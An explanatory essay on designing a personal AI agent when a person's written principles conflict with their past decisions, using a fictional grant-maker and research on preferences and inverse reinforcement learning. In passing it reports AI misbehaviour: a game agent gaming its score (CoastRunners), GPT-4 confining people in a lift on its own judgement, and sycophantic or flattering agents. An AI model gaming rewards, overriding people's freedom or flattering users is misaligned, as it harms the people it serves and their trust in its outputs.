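# Building an AI agent on one person's written principles when that person's past decisions contradict them

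## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions or take actions for one person. The builder gives it material from that person's life, such as essays, messages, instructions and sometimes a log of past choices. Some people also write down the principles they decide by and want the agent to apply them. If the logged choices contradict those principles, the builder has to decide what the agent should do in similar cases.

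Companies already use similar agents. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained one to think and write as he does, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (June 2026). He built it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it helped him with drafts. He liked the results enough to open it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now discuss a matter with it before they bring it to him. By that description, most of the material is Allaire explaining himself. His actual decisions would be included only where an internal message records one, so an agent like this could learn how he says he decides and miss any difference from how he actually does.

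Other executives have similar projects. In April 2026 Meta was building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for its staff to talk to, and Fortune (2026) lists his mannerisms, tone and public statements among the training material. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained an AI double on about two million words of his own content.

### The case of Mara Lind

Mara Lind, a fictional person used here to illustrate the problem, runs a foundation that makes grants to other organisations. Her files record 200 grant decisions. One of her written principles is never to fund an organisation whose reserves would cover less than six months of running costs. In 30 of the 200 cases, the applicant fell below that line. Lind turned down 21 of those applicants and funded the other 9.

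Lind went against the rule in nine of the 30 cases where it applied, or 30%. The rate across all 200 cases is only 4.5%, but that understates how often she departed from the rule, because it prescribed nothing in the other 170. Her 21 refusals fit the rule, though she may have turned some of those applicants down for reasons unrelated to reserves.

*Written principles* are the rules and priorities a person has set down for the agent to follow. The *decision record* is the person's past decisions, together with the known circumstances of each. It includes the circumstances because a list of 200 yeses and noes wouldn't show which 30 cases the reserves rule covers. A *departure* is a past decision that differs from what the written principles prescribe for that case. Lind has nine of them. Calling a decision a departure doesn't imply fault, since it might turn out to be a clerical error in the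 file or an excellent decision.

Economists have older terms for roughly the same split. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or would choose. A *revealed preference* is what their choices suggest they want, under some assumption about how they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) applies these terms to AI agents. In that paper, the stated preference is a set of instructions that a person writes for the agent, and the revealed preference comes from past choices that the agent receives as data. People who build personalised agents often use "explicit" and "implicit" instead, as in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

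Neither kind of evidence directly measures what someone wants. Stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, according to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), while revealed preferences come from situations with real trade-offs. The word "revealed" also suggests that a fully formed preference existed before the choice. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* treats that as an open question, because preferences shift with context and framing, and people may construct them as they choose. If Lind worked out what she wanted only when she considered an applicant, her nine grants are still evidence, but of something less settled than a hidden rule.

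That definition depends heavily on the assumption about how people choose. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. She may have said toast only to impress her friends, in which case her choices are the better guide to what she wants. Or she may really want to start eating healthily and take the cake in moments of weakness, in which case a method that trusts her choices will misread what she wants. Someone who sees only what Alice ate cannot tell which explanation is right.

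### Scoring outcomes and following rules

Researchers have two main ways of turning a person's values into something a machine can use. One uses scores, which can be learned from behaviour such as past decisions, and the other uses text, such as written principles.

A *reward function* is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person is taken to value them. In the simple form that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use, each outcome has measurable features, each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. For a grant-maker (the numbers here are made up, and are not Lind's) it might be

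$$r = b - w \cdot m$$

where *b* is the number of people the applicant serves, in thousands, *m* is how many months its reserves fall short of six, and *w* is how much each missing month counts against it. Say the agent funds anything that scores above zero. An applicant that serves 4,000 people and is two months short scores 2 if *w* is 1, and gets the money. If *w* is 3 it scores −2 and does not.

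An agent that maximises such a score will exploit whatever the formula leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its points. It went in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The formula also cannot reproduce the "never" in Lind's rule, because whatever finite value *w* has, an applicant that serves enough people will outweigh the missing months. Philosophers call such a limit a side-constraint, which restricts what an agent may do to get a good score but is not part of the sum. Gabriel doubts that designers can reliably guarantee respect for one kind of side-constraint, people's rights, in systems that mainly optimise.

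In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine is given the behaviour and has to find a reward function that would account for it. The main difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy in the 2000 paper that Gabriel cites. In the formula above, if the grant-maker funds the applicant that is two months short, *w* must be below 2, but 0.1 fits that decision as well as 1.9 does, and the two values would score the next applicant very differently. More decisions narrow the range, but only if one assumes something about how the person decides. A common assumption, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe, is that people are noisily rational. They choose almost at random between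 options of nearly equal value and almost always choose the better option when the difference is large.

*Constitution-based training* starts from written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed it at Anthropic, using around ten short principles to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy, and in its revision advised against doing it. After several rounds of criticism and revision, the researchers train the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair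 that better fits a principle. These choices, along with human judgements of which answers are helpful, train a separate scoring model, and the main model is then trained to earn higher scores from it. This method therefore also uses a reward function, but part of it comes from a model's reading of a written text.

The principles used in this procedure don't have to be about harm. *Open Character Training* (2025) uses it to give models a chosen persona, including a sycophantic one whose constitution has the model enthusiastically agree with the user's opinions. Someone could use Lind's principles as the constitution instead.

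Even a written rule has to be interpreted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, controlled an imaginary lift and was told to obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. The city was under lockdown for a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later, under the same laws, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there now risked more harm. Lind's rule looks much tighter than Asimov's, but someone still has to decide whether a donor's signed but unpaid pledge counts as reserves, and the answer could change how many of the 30 cases fall under the rule.

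Many personal agents involve no training of this sort, and their builders instead give an existing model some files to read. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (Zhang, 2026) describes a layout already found in agent software such as OpenClaw. The agent loads a short file of identity and principles at the start of every session, and it searches a growing set of dated notes on past cases when something similar comes up. An agent built this way for Lind would always have the reserves rule in its context. When a charity with thin reserves applied, the search might well retrieve notes on some of the nine grants, and the model would then read both the prohibition and the precedents.

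One response is to let the person set how strictly the agent follows the text. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) gives users a dial from 1 to 5 for each constitution they select, such as a vegan diet or a set of religious food laws. This is sensible for someone who holds one set of rules more firmly than another. It doesn't help much with Lind, who followed the same rule in 21 cases but not in 9 others, because a lower setting would loosen the rule without indicating which applicants to loosen it for.

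### Predicting, advising and deciding

What counts as a mistake depends on what the agent is for. It could predict what Lind would do, advise as she would, or decide in her place. Suppose a new charity applies with four months of reserves.

A predicting agent is right when its answer matches what Lind goes on to do. It treats the nine departures like any other data, and uses the written rule only as far as it helps to forecast her decisions. If the agent knew nothing about the charity except its four months, it would estimate from the record roughly a 30% chance of a grant, and its best single guess would be a refusal, which is also what the rule prescribes. An agent that always guessed refusal would have been right in 21 of the 30 past cases but missed every departure. It would be 70% accurate without being able to predict any of the decisions that matter here. A predictor also has to copy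 the person's mistakes. If someone approves more grants when the pile is nearly finished, a good predictor will forecast more approvals at that point, even if that person would dislike seeing the habit written down.

Allaire's agent advises Circle's employees, and agents like it can also advise people at home. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, reports on a mother who gave an AI clone her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. An advising agent is right when it gives the advice the person would give, and people can sincerely recommend a rule they don't always keep. So a mismatch between the person's principles and past decisions isn't necessarily an error the agent should remove. If one of Lind's staff asked about the charity with four months of reserves, they would probably want to know both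 that the rule is against funding it and that Lind has funded nine applicants below the rule's threshold.

Hiding the mismatch could do more damage when the agent advises the same person it copies. Ottino and Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, worry about executives whose agents return their existing views in a more persuasive form. They distinguish a "peacemaker", which resolves contradictions into a coherent answer, from a "sensemaker", which exposes contradictions and looks for evidence that does not fit, and they want anyone who uses AI to think to have a sensemaker. Their article is an opinion piece without measurements, but the distinction applies directly to Lind. A peacemaker would find some explanation that reconciles the rule with the nine grants, while a sensemaker would show her the nine files and ask her about the mismatch.

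A deciding agent commits the foundation's money, so the conflict becomes a question about authority. Ellis and Huang's experiment comes close to this job. Their subjects chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions, and AI agents then made new lottery choices that could determine the subjects' real bonus payments. However, Ellis and Huang scored the agents as predictors, by how often they matched the choices the subjects made on the same new problems. That seems fair for small gambles, since it is hard to name a better standard than the person's own choice. It is less obviously fair for someone in Lind's position, who might later want to reverse her next decision too.

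Gabriel lists what an agent that acts for one person might be guided by instead: the person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, or their actual well-being. Lind's rule, read literally, is an instruction, while the nine grants fall under revealed preferences. What she would want if fully informed may match the rule, the grants, or neither. In economics, *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) makes a similar distinction between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, and normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests.

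The deciding agent has to either pay the charity or turn it away, whereas a predictor can give a probability and an adviser can present both sides. If the agent pays, it breaks a rule in which Lind wrote "never". If it refuses a charity that Lind would have funded, the charity loses the grant and she may never hear about it.

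## Collecting the principles, and how well people describe their own choices

Lind may have written the reserves rule in her file herself, or someone else may have edited it from something she said in an interview. The way a builder collects a person's principles affects their content, and even a careful account can be a poor guide to what the person later chooses.

### Ways to get principles into writing

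The easiest way to collect someone's principles is to ask for free text. People can use their own terms and bring up things the builder wouldn't have thought to ask about, but they tend to write very little. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, people's instructions to their agents averaged 239 characters, or two or three sentences. Claude's descriptions of the same people's choices, written under the same directions, averaged 1,546. Longer isn't necessarily better, but 239 characters leave little room for exceptions, and writers skip whatever seems too obvious to mention. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and could end up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover.

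An interviewer's follow-up questions can recover some of what free text leaves out. If someone asked Lind whether she would ever fund a charity with four months of reserves, she might say yes, if it was about to receive a large government payment, a condition that isn't in her rule. But interviews invite people to give reasons, and people can give a convincing reason for a choice without knowing what caused it. The interviewer also picks the topics, and a leading question can prompt someone to state a principle they don't hold.

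Some builders prefer numbers, so they ask people to rate their priorities on a scale. The answers are easy to compare and resemble the weights in a reward function. But people rate almost everything as important. In PRISM, a public dataset about what people want from AI, participants rated seven qualities of an AI's answers from 0 to 100, and the averages for helpfulness, factuality and fluency were all between 86 and 90. Neither ratings nor reward weights can express a hard limit such as Lind's six months.

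The builder can also give the person specific cases, real or invented, and ask what they would do and why. Cases bring out details that people don't think of in the abstract, but they take a lot of time and only cover the situations someone thought to include. Someone also has to generalise from the answers, and two people could infer quite different rules from the same ten answers. Invented cases also lack the trade-off in a real grant, which uses up money that another applicant could have had.

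These methods may not give the same answers. The psychologist Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that people answer systematically differently when asked for their preferences in ways that should be equivalent. In the best-known example, people choosing between two bets often take the one with a likely small prize, then put a higher price on the one with an unlikely large prize. So if Lind's ratings conflict with her verdicts on cases, she hasn't necessarily been careless with either.

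Some of a judgement may not fit into words, whichever method the builder uses. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated the size of this part when groups of people judge texts, for example when reviewers accept papers or examiners grant patents. They trained one model directly on the texts and verdicts. A second model saw only how each text scored on a large set of written criteria, which algorithms had generated using the verdicts. By this measure, words could capture at least 85% of the preference in code, maths, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

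Grant-making seems closest to peer review, which is discouraging for Lind. However, these figures are for preferences that many people share, and the method doesn't separate individual taste from noise. The leftover part also tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, so it might be smaller for one person. But the algorithms had access to the verdicts and could propose criteria for as long as they kept improving, so someone writing from memory will probably capture less.

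### Instructions compared with choices

Ellis and Huang's experiment is the most direct test of whether an agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose. They analysed 267 American adults, who each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent. The subjects could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it. They then chose between 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to score the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from different kinds of information:

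| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Claude's own description of the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Claude could get 65% right knowing nothing about the person (first row), since some of the lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives and most people picked them. Compared with that baseline, the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. The three-point difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but amounts to about 0.4 of a problem per person over 13 problems. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to expose inconsistencies, but two easy ones were not.

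Claude's descriptions (third row) did significantly better than the subjects' own instructions, and about as well as the raw choices. So a written description could convey nearly all the useful information in those 13 choices, but the subjects had trouble writing one. They used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. The quality of the description also matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it scored only 71% with its own descriptions, no better than with the subjects' instructions, but 74% with Claude's descriptions.

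Individual results varied widely around these averages. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this must be luck, because one extra correct prediction out of 13 was enough to make an agent the "better" one. But who benefited from choices was also related to a kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people who prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under the standard economic theory of risk they shouldn't, because the ratio between the probabilities hasn't changed.

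Each subject had four chances to show a reversal of this general kind. The two agents did not differ significantly for subjects who showed none, but the advantage of choices was about six points larger for those who showed all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions and so are harder to put into words. Someone who likes certainty for its own sake has to explain both that preference and how much risk they will take.

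Subjects were also bad at telling which agent would represent them better. They had to pick one to make lottery choices for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out more accurate, which isn't significantly better than a coin toss. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the mistake was in their expectations. Those who picked the instructions-based agent expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. With only 13 test problems, chance partly determines which agent counts as more accurate, so the subjects' judgement may have been a little better than it looks. Even so, a builder shouldn't treat Lind's confidence in her own text as evidence that it describes her well.

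These percentages don't apply directly to Lind. The subjects were describing 13 unfamiliar gambles they had just seen, whereas she has made 200 grant decisions and has had time to think about them. Her rule also includes a number that anyone can check. She might describe herself much more accurately than they did, or she might have grown attached to a flattering description over the years.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

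A person's priorities can be sincere and still tell an agent very little about the next decision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this with the PRISM data. The 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them. They then rated 29,347 actual answers from 21 language models, with up to four models responding to the same question. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who ranked factuality highly, for instance, gave a bigger bonus to factual answers. Leaving out some adjustments, their model of the rating was

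$$s = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\, x_k$$

where *α* is the starting level for that conversation, *x<sub>k</sub>* measures how much of quality *k* the answer has, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is how highly the person ranked that quality relative to the others. *β<sub>k</sub>* is the bonus that an average participant gives, and *γ<sub>k</sub>* is the extra bonus from people who ranked it higher. If people reward what they say they care about, *γ<sub>k</sub>* should be positive.

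The average across the seven qualities was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08, so Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero. An answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points, though the survey hadn't asked about length.

The measures of *x<sub>k</sub>* were too crude to show that people don't know what they want. The measure of "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, and the measure of "safe" counted cautionary phrases. Neither had much to do with how factual or safe participants found the answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced these counts with other participants' perceptions of each model's answers, the average rose to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who said they cared about safety did tend to favour models that others found safe. So people's stated priorities were related to their choices, though not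 through features that a program could easily count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from averaging over many raters.

For length, the feature that mattered most, participants' specific requests were more useful than the seven relative priorities, which added no detectable information about how much someone valued it. Some participants commented that answers were too long, or asked for more detail. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The software that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of the requests.

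However, almost nothing personal helped to predict which answers people would prefer. A model with no information about individuals ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's stated priorities didn't improve on that, and adding their comments gained only 0.13 percentage points. Preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from a person's other ratings didn't help either, except that knowing which models the person liked may have added 0.13 points. A better general model added 1.11 points. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, which was too few to determine individual tastes. The results therefore suggest that a short record can be as uninformative as a vague list of priorities, and they don't favour the record over the text.

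News readers also usually name their main interest but describe the rest less accurately. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares 698 people's stated interests with the news categories they clicked on. For 77% of them, the most-clicked category was among their stated interests. But the average overlap between the two lists was only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two lists of five that share two categories would score 0.25. Clicks also depend on what the app shows, so the app may explain part of the mismatch.

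*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to provide much stronger evidence that people's past choices predict their later ones better than their survey answers do. Sixty people answered a survey about their reading, then picked the better of two short passages 100 times. A model trained on 90 of a person's picks predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best method using survey answers, some of them to demographic questions, reached about 63%. Guessing would get 50%.

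The 75.8% is probably too high. Chung and colleagues trained that model in ten rounds, checked it against the test passages after every round, and reported the best result. With only about ten test passages at a time, some rounds will do well by luck. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose result wasn't selected this way, reached only about 62% from the same picks, roughly the same as a language model using the survey answers alone (61.4%). The more flexible model may be better at capturing taste, but the study can't show by how much. It does show that the survey answers were of some use, and that a few dozen choices don't necessarily predict better than those answers.

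### Why people misdescribe their own decisions

Psychologists have been comparing people's accounts of their judgements with the judgements themselves for more than fifty years. They usually give someone many cases, fit a formula to the person's verdicts, and compare the fitted weights with the ones the person reports. A researcher could use Lind's 200 decisions to fit weights for factors such as reserves and people served, then ask her to divide 100 points among the same factors. In their 1971 review of such studies, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people tended to overstate the influence of minor factors and understate their reliance on a few major ones. If Lind is typical, she might list eight considerations when two account for most of her decisions.

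However, a mismatch doesn't prove that the person is wrong. Rakow (2014) explains in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the test compares two reconstructions of how someone decides, one inferred from their verdicts and one from their description. Either can fail, and if the person decides by a cut-off, fitted weights and self-reported points will both miss it. Self-knowledge is also harder to check when there is no correct answer, as in choosing a house. Cash and Oppenheimer (2023) developed a measure of how well people know their own weights in such choices.

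People also seem better at recognising their way of deciding than at describing it. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), many people could pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from among those fitted to other people's. This is encouraging for a builder who wants to show Lind a description of her decisions and ask whether it sounds like her.

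*Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives a more pessimistic view. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, a power saw ran in the hall while people watched a film. Afterward, 55% of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings.

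Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by recalling its actual cause. As evidence, they noted that people who had only read about some of the experiments predicted much the same causes that the participants had reported. An explanation can still be correct on this view, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

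These studies have serious limitations, and Nisbett and Wilson admitted several of them. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Position might have been only one of several causes, so a shopper could truthfully give another, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further and argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. These studies don't show that Lind has no idea why she funded the nine charities. But if any of her staff could have guessed her explanation without seeing the files, it's only weak evidence of what happened.

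### Principles people believe but don't follow

People can also describe a principle accurately, believe it, and still fail to act on it. Stephen Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995) combined 88 studies that measured people's attitudes and later their behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Attitudes therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in behaviour (0.38 squared), which is enough to be useful but leaves most of it unexplained.

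Those studies can't show what happens when someone changes their mind. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, combined 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour moved by 0.36, a little over half as much. If Lind decides after reading her files to be stricter about reserves, an agent shouldn't assume that her next 30 decisions will be as strict as she now intends.

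The correlation between attitudes and behaviour depends a great deal on how specific the question is. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Their behaviour had a correlation of 0.08 with their attitudes towards birth control in general, and 0.57 with their attitudes towards using the pill during those two years. A general attitude is compatible with many actions, so a woman could approve of birth control while using another method or trying for a child. Similarly, someone who says "I care about financial stability" could say yes or no to a charity that has four months of reserves.

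People's behaviour can also fail to match their attitudes within a single sitting. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. An agent that relied on the ratings would avoid AI-written stories for these readers, although the time they spent and the price they would pay give it no reason to.

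Hypothetical answers can be a poor guide to moral choices too. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. When the situation was hypothetical, 66% said they would press the button, compared with 84% who pressed it when they believed the situation was real. Participants' answers to a set of standard moral dilemmas on paper didn't predict what they did either. This is a problem for anyone who collects principles through invented cases. The result also doesn't fit the common assumption that people fall short of the high ideals they state, since pressing the button isn't obviously the worse choice.

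Being skilled at stating principles doesn't guarantee that a person follows them, even for people who think about ethics for a living. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the professors outside philosophy, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. One dinner is a rough measure, and some of the ethicists who ate meat presumably saw nothing wrong with it. Ethicists' behaviour matched their attitudes more closely than the other two groups' did on voting, but less closely on giving to charity, so how well people follow their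 principles may vary from one principle to the next.

### Drafting a text that an agent can use

The most obvious improvement is to write principles about features that someone can check. "Financial stability matters" could become "do not fund an organisation whose unrestricted reserves cover less than six months of last year's running costs, and do not count unpaid pledges". The contraception study and Chen and colleagues' results on length both suggest that specific statements are more informative about specific choices. Neither tested written principles for an agent, so applying their results here is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one.

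A precise clause can leave out the reason someone had for it. Spangher and colleagues found that the more a model emphasised criteria people could put into words, the less it captured the preferences they couldn't. Lind could add a line about what the rule is for. If she wants to avoid funding projects that collapse halfway through, a charity's low reserves may be less worrying when its landlord has just forgiven its rent. The forgiven rent is irrelevant if she thinks charities should learn to save.

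The text should also include a few worked cases, each with the facts, the decision and Lind's reason for it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two past choices helped as much as a person's whole set of instructions, but only if the choices were difficult. An applicant with five and a half months of reserves and an excellent programme would therefore be far more informative than a charity Lind turned down for having no reserves and a poor track record. It would be especially informative alongside a similar applicant that she decided the other way. Real decisions are preferable to invented ones where the file has them, because people behaved very differently once they believed the mice were real. Lind's reasons should be marked as her own explanations, since they may not be what swayed her.

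The builder can also have a language model write a first draft from the record and ask Lind to correct it. This uses two findings: a good AI-written description predicted people's choices better than their own instructions did, and many people can recognise their own way of deciding. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a similar method for writing style, which infers a written description of someone's preferences from things they have written. A language model then grades the description against the user's true preferences. Nobody has a list of Lind's true preferences, so she has to grade the draft herself.

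She may judge the draft too leniently, because people accept plausible explanations of their own behaviour and a language model is very good at writing them. The draft could also be poor. In LiteraryTaste, a profile that a model wrote from 90 of a person's choices predicted only about 61% of the rest, no better than the survey answers. And a draft that fits the record will tend to turn Lind's departures from her principles into policy. For example, it might require six months of reserves "except for organisations she already knows well". That could accurately describe the nine grants and still be a rule she would be ashamed to have.

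For that reason, Lind should be able to mark each clause as something she does, something she wants the agent to do, or both. She should also write her own version before she sees the draft. Chung and colleagues ran their survey before the reading task because the passages might change people's ideas about their own taste, and a fluent description of 200 decisions could easily do the same to Lind. If she has already written "never" where the draft has "except", she and the builder can see the disagreement; otherwise, she might approve the exception without noticing that she would once have ruled it out.

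## Inferring what the person values from past decisions

A builder who doesn't trust Lind's description of herself can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer her values from the 200 decisions. The method depends on knowing what options she had, and a file of approved and rejected applications leaves out much of that information.

### What the record leaves out

Suppose Lind funded a charity with four months of reserves in a quarter when no other charity applied and any unspent money would have gone back to a donor. Her only alternative was to fund nothing. A program that assumes she could have funded any charity in the file will infer that thin reserves hardly bother her. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic.

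The record may also not show what the person believed at the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes a puzzle in which someone walks a long way round and eats at a vegetarian café. One participant guessed that he had wanted noodles, found the noodle shop closed and settled for the café. Anyone who only counts meals would conclude that he likes vegetarian food. Similarly, Lind might have funded a charity because its accounts showed eight months of reserves, a figure an auditor later corrected to four. If her file holds only the corrected accounts, the grant looks like a departure from her rule, although she thought she was following it.

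A person's record of decisions omits cases that never reached them. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that inferred a woman's preferences from the state of a room she had walked through. When an unbroken vase stood in her way, the robot inferred that she had avoided it on purpose, and avoided it too. When the vase was nowhere near her route, the robot gave breaking it a weight of almost zero and walked through it. If Lind's assistant turns away every applicant with less than two months of reserves, Lind's record contains no refusals of such applicants, and an agent could wrongly infer that Lind gives low reserves almost no weight.

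Other people may have shaped the outcome too. Suppose a board member insisted on six of Lind's nine grants. That leaves 24 cases that Lind decided freely, and she funded three of them, so her own rate of departure is 12.5% rather than 30%. Separating the two influences can be harder than subtracting a few cases. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a player's exact reward function can be impossible to recover if an observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies. If the board has always treated Lind the same way, the record can't show what she would do under a different board.

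The builder can fill some of these gaps from budget reports, dated copies of the accounts, the assistant's rejection list and board minutes. The formulas below can't supply the missing information.

### A model of noisy choice

The standard model turns the assumption that people are noisily rational into a formula. If the options are A and B, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(u_A - u_B)}}$$

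where *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* are the values of the two options and *k* is how consistently the person chooses the better one. If *k* is 1, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. At *k* = 0 the person is tossing a coin, and at a very high *k* they almost never pick the worse option.

The same formula also works backwards, from choices to values:

$$k(u_A - u_B) = \ln\frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}$$

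Someone who picks A 88% of the time could have a two-point preference and a *k* of 1, or a one-point preference and a *k* of 2. These choices determine only the product of the preference and *k*, so the examples below set *k* to 1.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and machine-learning researchers explain the randomness in people's choices. Economists usually attribute it to things the person could see but the observer couldn't, while some machine-learning methods treat it as error. One of Lind's odd-looking grants could therefore be a lapse or a sensible response to something nobody wrote down, and the formula gives it the same probability either way.

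A program can estimate the weight *w* on each missing month from the grant-maker's decisions, using the earlier formula, *r = b − w·m*, with a score of zero for a refusal. For example, it might start with *w* equally likely to be 1 or 3. The grant-maker then funds a charity that serves 4,000 people and is two months short. That decision had an 88% chance if *w* is 1 and a 12% chance if *w* is 3, so the probability that *w* is 1 rises from 50% to 88%. Next, the grant-maker refuses a charity that serves 2,000 people and is also two months short. That refusal had a 50% chance if *w* is 1 and a 98% chance if *w* is 3, so the probability that *w* is 1 falls to 79%.

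This is a tiny version of *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. The program starts with a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies that by the probability of the decisions under that function, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A real program considers far more than two reward functions and returns a range of plausible weights, which is useful when there are only 30 relevant cases.

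Decisions also affect later decisions. If Lind makes a large grant in March, she has less to give in June, so a refusal in March might only mean that she was saving money. To allow for this, the program replaces the value of an option with the value of everything that is likely to follow from it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action, and *p* is the probability that the action leads to each new situation *s′*. *V* is the value the person can expect from then on, given that their later choices will be noisy too, and *β* is how much they care about the future compared with the present. The probability of each action is proportional to *e<sup>kQ</sup>*. For two actions, this is the same formula as before.

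*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* uses this model to find a single best set of weights. The program starts with some weights, calculates how a person with those weights would behave, and compares the totals with the real record. Suppose Lind's grants went to charities with 14 missing months between them, but the simulated grants went to charities with 25. The program raises *w* and tries again until the totals match. Many patterns of behaviour could produce the same totals, so the method picks the most random one (the one with the highest entropy) to avoid adding regularities the data don't require.

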